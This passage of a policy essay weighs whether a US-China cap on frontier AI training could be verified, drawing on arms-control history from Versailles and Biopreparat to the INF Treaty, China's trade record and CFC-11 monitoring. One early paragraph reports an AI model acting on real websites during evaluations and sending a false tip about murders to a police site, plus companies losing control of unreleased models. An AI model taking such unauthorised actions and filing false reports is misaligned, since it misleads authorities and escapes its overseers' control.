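The public learned from these episodes what insiders thought of their employers. A foreign government checking an AI limit would need more specific facts, such as the size of a training run, and those are harder to find. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that as of January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, although Google and Anthropic were competing with models of similar strength. Outsiders could not say for certain which companies had crossed this threshold, even though it is written into California law and the American AI industry is the most open in the world.

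Incidents can also take months to surface. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press accounts. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. The groups were lobbying for binding rules, but the Philadelphia case supports them on this point.

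### Two programmes that stayed secret

The United States has hidden forbidden work from the public before. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins and ordered the stocks destroyed. A CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a laboratory in Washington. It was still there when the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins, came into force in March 1975. The public learned of it that September, when a Senate committee under Frank Church held hearings.

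The secret had lasted about five years. Press reports of illegal CIA spying had led the Senate to set up the committee, and the CIA found the toxin while searching its own records and storerooms during the investigations. No whistleblower or reporter revealed it directly. William Colby, the agency's director, testified that the scientist had acted without authority. If so, even the president didn't know that the country was breaking his order. Exposure ended the programme, but it involved only a few vials, and no senior official wanted to defend it.

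The National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance was much larger. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to intercept certain international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders that the law required. The *New York Times* published the story in December 2005, a little over four years later. It had held the story for about a year after the administration argued that publication would damage national security.

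Congress didn't stop the surveillance in those years, although a few of its leaders knew about it. The senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that secrecy prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers about what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little else.

Exposure changed the programme but did not end the surveillance. Bush defended it in public the day after the story appeared. A judge in Detroit ruled it illegal in 2006. In January 2007 the administration moved the programme under the supervision of a secret court. An appeals court threw out the Detroit case that year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their own calls. In 2008 Congress passed a law that authorised much of the surveillance and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that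 had helped. The FBI searched the home of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had tipped off the newspaper, but prosecutors never charged him.

A democracy can therefore keep a forbidden programme secret for four or five years, and perhaps longer, since nobody can count the programmes that were never exposed. Exposure after that long would come far too late for an AI limit, because a large training run can take less than two weeks. By the time a reporter had the story, the company or agency that trained the model could have been using it for years.

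However, the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the programme each year. The chance that n people keep the secret for t years is then 0.99^(n × t). Fifty people have about a 60 percent chance of keeping it for a year, while five hundred have less than 1 percent. But five hundred people have a 28 percent chance of keeping it for three months, which is long enough for a large training run. Agencies can lower each insider's chance of exposing the programme by vetting staff and telling each person only what the job requires. The people working on a run also need not all know its total size or that it breaks an agreement.

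A secret run at a private laboratory would probably be harder to hide than the CIA's vials, because it needs a large data centre and many staff with friends at rival companies. A run inside a classified government facility would be more like the surveillance programme. The critics are right that openness raises the chance of exposure, but the American record doesn't support their view that exposure is almost certain.

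### Leaving lawfully

Other governments have a different reason to doubt American promises. A new president can leave an agreement openly, without breaking any law.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles and let either side leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. When 32 members of Congress sued to stop him, a federal court dismissed the case as one that judges should not decide. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, without a Senate vote. President Trump abandoned it in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

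Congress can do little to hold a president to a treaty, as the US withdrawal from Open Skies shows. That 1992 treaty allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. Congress passed a law requiring the president to give it 120 days' notice before withdrawing. In 2020 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional, because only the president may decide to leave a treaty. The United States had left by November. Mulligan notes that the opinion binds only the executive branch and that some scholars think it goes too far, but no court has overruled it.

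Senate approval therefore offers foreign governments less security than they might expect. A president can leave a treaty the Senate approved about as easily as the Iran deal, which the Senate never voted on. A domestic statute is harder to escape, because only Congress can repeal it. A federal law capping AI training would still bind American companies after a president left the treaty, unless Congress had tied the law to the treaty. China might reasonably care more about whether the cap was in a statute than whether the Senate had approved the treaty.

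The same record weakens the fear that the United States would be trapped in an agreement while China cheated. A president who became convinced that China was cheating could give notice of withdrawal alone, but would need Congress's help to free companies from any law it had passed to carry out the agreement. Withdrawal is legally easy, so only poor intelligence or a lack of political will would keep the country in.

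China's Foreign Ministry publicly regretted the American withdrawals from both the Iran deal and Open Skies. But Chinese writers discussing the recent American proposals to slow AI down concentrate on the motives behind them. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argues that American companies want a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up. "No company will actually slow down," Ma says. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them a decisive lead.

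The Fudan researchers point out that Anthropic published its call for the option of a pause on 4 June 2026, three days after filing confidentially to go public, and released two powerful new models on 9 June. They argue that a company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally, and that the Pentagon's agreements were moving advanced AI into places that outsiders can't inspect. Some of this is unfair, because Anthropic had said it would slow down only if others verifiably did the same. But American critics have the same worry about secret work in China, and after the toxin and surveillance cases the researchers' worry is hard to call groundless.

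Advocates of a slowdown also give Chinese readers some reason for suspicion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for American laws to slow frontier AI and for coordination with China on safety. But it opposes a general pause, partly to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and supports keeping American export controls on China.

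## What happened when open and closed states signed the same arms limits?

Critics of an AI limit expect China to cheat partly because other closed states have cheated. Dodge and Hochberg name two precedents, Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Defenders of arms control point to limits that Moscow kept and to rules that democracies broke. Closed states did cheat, once on an enormous scale. But the cases differ greatly in how long the cheating stayed secret and how much the cheaters gained, and Germany was a democracy for thirteen of the fifteen years it cheated.

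### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The Allies got Germany's consent by threatening to invade, according to *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* from German History in Documents and Images. Because Germany was coerced and the Allies didn't accept the same limits, the treaty is a poor model for an agreement that both sides would sign voluntarily.

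German officers began evading the treaty almost at once. They kept a version of the general staff under another name, trained extra men through militias and veterans' leagues, and used firms in Sweden, the Netherlands and elsewhere to develop banned weapons. According to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, the army's commander told the cabinet in February 1927 that he had about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, but only enough ammunition for one day of battle.

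Germany was then a parliamentary democracy, and its lively press exposed some of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian*, and then the Social Democratic politician Philipp Scheidemann, revealed the army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union. The government fell, but the cooperation continued. Five years later a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying secrets in an article about the hidden air force. These events count against the critics' premise that democracies obey arms limits.

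The Allies knew about most of Germany's cheating. Their inspectors stayed until January 1927, and Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors found every significant breach of the first three years. After they left, military attachés detected breaches about as well. The British noticed that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a general staff, and that the army's "dummy" anti-tank guns had wooden barrels on carriages made largely of steel. The cheating did not noticeably speed up after the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll says this was partly because the limits had become German law and many Germans supported them.

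In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the terms. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Germany faced no consequences that would have dissuaded it is therefore too strong for the early years.

Senator Wallop's complaint that democracies prefer not to know about breaches fits the 1930s well, when Germany really was a closed state. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament. The British War Office agreed with about 90 percent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office avoided replying for months because it didn't want to upset a disarmament conference. Late that year Hitler decided to treble the army. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League of Nations would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". The Allies had also withheld their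 own inspectors' findings from 1927 until a Belgian senator had them published in 1933, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Germany's Obligations*.

Germany gained few weapons from the evasions before 1933. In 1931 the army had about ten tanks and 70 aircraft. The knowledge it gained may have mattered more, since many writers attribute the speed of Hitler's rearmament to the prototypes of the 1920s.

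### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A laboratory that studies how a disease spreads may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency called the two kinds of research "virtually indistinguishable".

The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the new programme to a top-secret order of 1971. The order created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. Alibek, its former deputy chief, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the agency grew to more than forty sites.

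The motives were partly domestic. Soviet biologists lagged behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering, and the armed forces had it. Zilinskas also thinks the programme's backers probably told sceptical generals that the United States had lied about giving up biological weapons in 1969 and had moved the work to private companies and universities. If so, American openness did not reassure the generals.

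In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility, as the National Security Archive notes. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian and American researchers traced the outbreak and its 68 deaths to spores from the facility only in the 1990s, after interviewing survivors and studying health records, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

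Western governments had suspected one site, but they did not learn about the whole programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that Soviet officials decided to keep hiding their biological weapons work despite protests from the United States and Britain. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to calling it purely defensive, and outsiders still can't enter the military institutes.

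The Soviet Union gained new strains of disease and the factories to produce them, but their military purpose is less clear. The scientists Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed guessed that the generals would use them on the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China, but none had clearance to know. The secrecy also reduced the programme's value, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Even so, this is the critics' best example, because a closed state signed a ban it was already breaking, hid the scale of the breach for 17 years, and stopped only when its government fell.

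### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Large radars can guide a nationwide missile defence and take years to build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviet Union built one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

An American satellite first detected the Soviet radar in July 1983. By then it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. So satellites can miss even a ten-storey structure for a while if nobody knows where to look. Once the radar had been found, its position and direction were plain, and the argument turned to what it was for.

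Soviet officials claimed that the radar would track objects in space, but in an internal note of December 1986 they conceded that it broke the ABM Treaty. In public, they complained about a new American radar in Greenland, an objection set out in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The United States replied that it was modernising a station older than the treaty.

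In this case, the United States refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted that treaty. Construction stopped in October 1988, and a year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began dismantling the station in the spring of 1990 (Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

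The Soviet Union gained nothing from the radar, which never operated. Shevardnadze told the Americans that planners had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that a single, vulnerable radar of disputed purpose mattered little strategically.

### Russia's banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991 and inspected each other's compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and by the mid-2000s Russia was probably developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

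Russian engineers exploited an exception in the INF Treaty that let either side test a missile from a fixed launcher on land to any range if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

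American officials saw worrying signs by 2008 and began telling members of Congress in late 2011. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. The United States tried talks, then economic measures against the companies involved and research on its own missile. None of this changed Russian policy. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. By then, Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

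James Mattis, then the nominee for defence secretary, said in 2017 that Russia's breach of the treaty would give it no "significant military advantage". That now looks a little complacent. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and that one had flown 1,200 kilometres (*Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). Russia has many other missiles that can reach as far, so the effect on the war was probably small. But the breach did give Russia a head start. The Pentagon tested a comparable missile within weeks of leaving the treaty, but the US Army had no launchers ready for its troops until about 2023.

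### Limits that Moscow kept

Compliance with the main ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons was much better. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Moscow admitted in 1976 that it was late in dismantling 41 old ones, and caught up within months. The START treaty of 1991 required both sides to cut to 6,000 warheads each, under its counting rules, by December 2001, and both did. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads from February 2018, and both met that limit too. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, though it promised to respect the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

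These limits applied to missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and fairly easy to count. The later treaties also required regular exchanges of data and allowed on-site inspections. A Soviet or Russian leader who wanted a secret force large enough to matter would have had to build, staff and test it under constant observation, and it would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy the United States.

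So a closed government can keep an important promise for decades. But the biological weapons programme, which ran during many of the same years under many of the same leaders, suggests that the government might not have kept this one without the monitoring.

### When democracies broke the rules

South Korea was a democracy in 2000 when scientists at a state research institute secretly used lasers to enrich uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the country should have declared the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It did so only in 2004, after accepting stricter reporting rules. The scientists had made about 200 milligrams, while a bomb needs many kilograms. Some of the uranium was enriched to 77 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, and inspectors found no sign that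 the work had continued.

The government said it hadn't known about the experiments. That may well be true, but it would mean that an open society with nuclear inspectors in the country failed for four years to notice what government employees were doing.

The American breach was bigger and entirely public. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their stockpiles by 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. The United States had destroyed about 90 percent by then and didn't finish until July 2023. Much of the delay arose because residents near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators. Congress then ordered a search for other methods, which took years to develop and build. Open institutions helped cause the breach, but they also made it nearly harmless, because everyone knew how much was left, where it was and when it would be destroyed.

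Russia missed the same deadline but finished sooner, in 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia kept an undeclared chemical weapon after destroying its declared stockpile. But a count of missed deadlines would make the United States look worse.

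### Why some breaches stayed hidden

| Breach | Began | First strong suspicion | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | 1920 | within months | inspectors, attachés, the press |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | 1979 | an accident, then a defector |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | several years before 1983 | 1983 | a satellite |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | mid-2000s | about 2008 | American intelligence |
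| South Korean enrichment | 2000 | 2004 | the government's own declaration |
| Late US chemical destruction | 2012 | known beforehand | public reports |

Secrecy at home helped the Soviet Union hide Biopreparat, but the same secretive state could hide the Krasnoyarsk radar only until a satellite passed over it. What each treaty prohibited made a bigger difference. A photograph could show that a radar was in the wrong place, but not the purpose of work with germs, which determined whether that work was a violation. The INF case falls between the two, because Russia's tests were visible but the exception for fixed launchers made them ambiguous.

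Inspection mattered too, though its effect is easy to exaggerate. The worst breach came under the treaty with no inspectors, and the INF breach probably began after inspections had ended. Yet attachés in Germany did about as well as the inspectors had. Burns and Urquidi point out, however, that the attachés couldn't produce official proof in public. British ministers used this as a reason for not supporting France, saying their evidence came from secret sources.

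Of the four breaches that critics cite, only Biopreparat was both large and hidden for a long time. Other governments knew about the German and Russian violations for years and did not stop them, which supports Dodge's worry about political will more than the R Street Institute's worry about secret cheating.

### Do democracies keep their promises better?

We can't use famous cases to estimate how often states keep their agreements, because those cases became famous when something went wrong. Political scientists have tried to measure this, but nobody has a reliable list of secret arms violations, so most of their research deals with alliances and economic treaties.

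Kurt Taylor Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, used records beginning in 1816 to measure how long military alliances lasted. Alliances between democracies outlasted both mixed alliances and those between non-democracies. Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) offers three reasons: outsiders can see what a democracy is doing, its constitution makes promises slow to approve and awkward to break, and its leaders may lose votes if they break them. But Gaubatz found no such advantage for mixed alliances, and an agreement between the United States and China would be mixed.

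An alliance can last a long time without being attacked, so its duration doesn't show whether its members would keep their promises. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell looked at wars between 1816 and 1944, checked what each treaty required, and found that allies did what they had promised about 75 percent of the time. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break these promises. Violations were also more likely when a state's power or political system had changed since it signed. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel later studied alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader had a different base of support. Such changes had no clear effect in democracies.

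Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argue the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argue that voters' preferences and governing majorities change, so a promise that one government favored may burden the next. They also found that democracies were less likely than other states to join wars in support of their allies. The American withdrawals from the Iran deal and Open Skies fit this account better than Lipson's.

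Wars are an imperfect test of whether allies are reliable. An aggressor is more likely to attack a country when it expects that country's allies to stay out, so the alliances tested in war are disproportionately the doubtful ones. An ally's failure to fight is also public, so none of these studies measures whether a government will secretly break a rule it claims to be keeping, which is what the critics fear from China.

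Research on treaties is a little more relevant. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons (2000) studied more than a hundred countries over about three decades, recording each year whether a country had accepted the duty and whether it restricted these payments. Countries that had accepted the duty imposed fewer restrictions. Among them, those with more respect for the rule of law at home tended to comply better. This supports the critics' reasoning about courts, although a country's legal system and its elections are different things.

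Jana von Stein returned to this subject in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), asking whether the countries that signed had been planning to remove their restrictions anyway. Once she allowed for the conditions that led them to sign, the treaty seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, comparing signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, and still found an effect. Both sides accept that signatories aren't a random sample, which makes it harder to infer a country's reliability from its record.

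Comparing compliance rates among signatories can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100 open and 100 closed states, and in each group 50 would keep a certain treaty and 50 would break it. All the states that would keep it sign. Among those that would break it, 40 open states stay out because their legislatures and lawyers object, while only 10 closed states stay out. Sixty open states therefore sign and 50 comply, a rate of 83 percent. Ninety closed states sign and 50 comply, a rate of 56 percent. The open states look far more trustworthy even though the two groups were equally willing to keep the treaty.

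Unequal detection biases the figures in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. If both groups break 20 percent of their promises, and researchers discover nine in ten of the open states' breaches but only half of the closed states', the recorded rates will be 18 percent for open states and 10 percent for closed ones.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties, meaning those that make states depart further from what they would otherwise do, need stronger enforcement. New START required little reduction from Russia, which had 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers when the treaty took effect in 2011, already below the ceilings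 of 1,550 and 700. The INF Treaty, by contrast, required the Soviet Union to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, about twice the American number, and the Soviets did so on schedule with inspectors watching.

An AI limit tight enough to be worth having would require both countries to change their behavior substantially. High compliance with treaties that require little change is therefore weak evidence of whether either country would keep to such a limit.

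### From weapons to AI

All this evidence is by analogy, since no country has yet signed a limit on frontier AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite the history of arms control but say it applies only as far as AI resembles a weapon. They also call it a "category error" to treat AI as something governments can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. The stronger this second argument is, the less critics or supporters can infer about AI from the missile and radar cases.

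This history applies better to some AI limits than to others. A restriction on AI research that builds better AI would resemble the biological weapons ban, because the forbidden work would happen in ordinary offices and look much like permitted work. A ceiling on training compute is closer to the limits on missile launchers, since it concerns large physical equipment. The match is imperfect because a data centre looks the same whether or not the training run inside it is legal, so a photograph could show that a state is able to breach the limit but rarely that it has done so.

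Timing is less favourable for an AI limit. Germany needed more than 18 months to reach Hitler's first target for the army, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished after years of construction. A frontier training run typically takes a few months, although building the data centre takes longer. The remedy at Krasnoyarsk, taking the radar apart, would also be harder to apply to AI, because a government caught with an illegal model could hand over one copy and keep another.

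A secret model might also be more useful than a secret weapon. Biopreparat's germs had no use in peacetime, but a model could help with research, espionage or the design of its successor as soon as it was finished. Each use would bring more people into contact with it, and some of them might reveal it.

The biggest difference with AI is that private companies build most frontier systems, largely for civilian customers, whereas governments or their contractors built the missiles and radars. A government that wanted to comply with an arms limit could mostly just stop ordering weapons, but under an AI limit it would have to restrain businesses with their own reasons to continue. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military depots, though chemical companies seldom want to make nerve gas, while AI companies very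 much want to build better models.

Private ownership also makes it harder for an open country to prove that it is complying. If Zilinskas is right, Soviet officials persuaded their generals that the United States had hidden its biological weapons work inside companies and universities, when it had stopped that work. American companies would have the chips, staff and motive to break an AI limit, so Chinese officials would have better grounds for the same suspicion.

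## How has China kept earlier agreements, and could it enforce an AI limit at home?

The critics' second premise is that China would not obey an AI limit. Leaders in Beijing could decide to cheat, or they could intend to comply but lose control of a company or a province. If they cheat, other countries have to detect it and penalize China. If they have lost control, foreign evidence and technical help may be enough, because Beijing would also want to stop the violators. Outsiders can't always tell which has happened, since a government can avoid learning about violations by not inspecting. The best clue is often how China responds after someone exposes a breach.

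### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage or set up inspections. Because of the word "knowingly", either government could also excuse a theft by saying it hadn't known what its hackers were doing.

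Intrusions did fall. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China. It counted about 60 a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so Xi may have promised to give up something he was already cutting back. FireEye attributed the decline to several things, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014.

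FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. Researchers later concluded that much of the hacking had moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, which was better at hiding it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with working with that ministry to steal from dozens of companies. China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of inventing the charges.

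By then the two countries were in a trade war, so another possible explanation is that Beijing kept the promise only until it stopped benefiting from good relations. If the American accusations are right, the central government decided to cheat, since the Ministry of State Security works for it.

### Trade rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. A panel of experts hears complaints that a member has broken WTO rules, and a government that loses has to change its policy or face retaliation. China usually changes something. After it lost a case over its export limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, it dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the export duties that May. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018) found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in nearly every completed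 case.

Some of those steps were small or very late. In 2012 a panel ruled that China was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies. China changed its rules, but American Express had to wait until 2020 for permission to process local payments, and Mastercard until 2023. The legal scholar Timothy Webster calls this sort of conduct "paper compliance".

China has done worse with promises that only its own officials could check. It had agreed to tell other WTO members about its subsidies, but it reported none until 2006 and left out provincial subsidies until 2016. American trade officials consider hidden support for industry a much bigger problem than the measures that WTO panels rule on. The Chinese government said in a 2018 white paper that it had kept its promises in full, noting that it had cut its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 percent.

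The United States also has a flawed record on trade rules. It has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. In 2022 it rejected a ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs in a case that China had brought. Anyone who cites China's trade record as a reason to expect it to comply less than democracies also has to account for the US record.

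WTO remedies also apply only to the future. The rare earths case took three years from the first complaint to the end of the duties, and China owed nothing for the time in between. Under an AI limit with the same procedure, a government could finish many training runs before it lost a case.

### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

Chris McGuire, who worked on American AI policy towards China under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments and would be unlikely to abide by an AI agreement. He gives no examples of broken commitments. The most serious recent accusations concern nuclear testing and biological weapons, and neither is settled.

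China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and tried to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

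DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton blast would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. It recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart near the stated time, but its data could not establish the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with an explosion, but it could also have come from an earthquake.

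China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the American accusation of secret nuclear testing "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). Newsday reported that China's ambassador in Geneva called it a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had said a few months earlier that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. But The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes an earlier American report that China frequently blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory, which would be strange if the data supported China's denial.

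Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but only once the treaty enters into force. The head of the Arms Control Association complained in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nine countries are holding that up by not ratifying. The United States and China are among them. In October 2026 a source told CNN that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The offer counts slightly in China's favour, though a visit six years after the event might find very little.

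The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if the department is right, it broke the treaty for several years. China has filed a declaration every year since 1989 but has never mentioned the programme or the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department thinks it made the weapons.

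The State Department's accusation about China's current work is more cautious. The department says outright that Russia and North Korea are violating the treaty, but says only that China's military research on toxins "raises concerns" and that it can't tell whether China ever got rid of its old programme. China refused to meet American officials about the matter in 2021 and cancelled another meeting in early 2022, according to The Washington Times (2022).

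Chinese officials reply that their country has always supported a complete ban on biological weapons (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). They also say that Washington judges others by standards it doesn't apply to itself (Prensa Latina, *China questions US report on non-proliferation of weapons*, 2025). A spokesman quoted by China Daily (2020) said that the United States alone had blocked a protocol to the convention. That complaint is well founded, since Washington rejected a draft in 2001 that would have created inspections. A workshop summary by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that the convention can't deal with suspicions about its most powerful members.

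China's record on arms exports is mixed. The government has stopped participating directly in nuclear-related proliferation and no longer transfers complete missile systems, but Chinese companies and individuals have continued proliferating, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by The Washington Times (2026). American officials blame weak export controls. They may be right, but the complaint is decades old. A government that can delete a professor's social media posts almost at once could probably monitor its missile-parts dealers more closely if it wanted to.

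### The ozone-depleting gas CFC-11

The clearest evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to phase out CFC-11. Factories once used this gas to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone layer. Developing countries had to end production by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped early.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, or roughly 25 percent. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not plausibly explain so large a rise, so someone was making CFC-11 again, probably in East Asia.

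Measurements from two monitoring stations helped researchers find out where the gas was coming from. One station is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the other is on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Their instruments measure clean background air when the wind blows from the open Pacific, and the concentration of the gas jumps when it blows from an industrial region. After 2012, the jumps at Gosan grew larger. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather records to work out where each batch of air had travelled in the days before it arrived, then used computer models to find the pattern of emissions that would best reproduce the measurements.

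*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019) puts eastern China's CFC-11 emissions at about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 13,400 tonnes a year in 2014–2017. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise. Nobody knows where the remainder came from, because the monitoring stations can't detect emissions from western China or much of the rest of the world.

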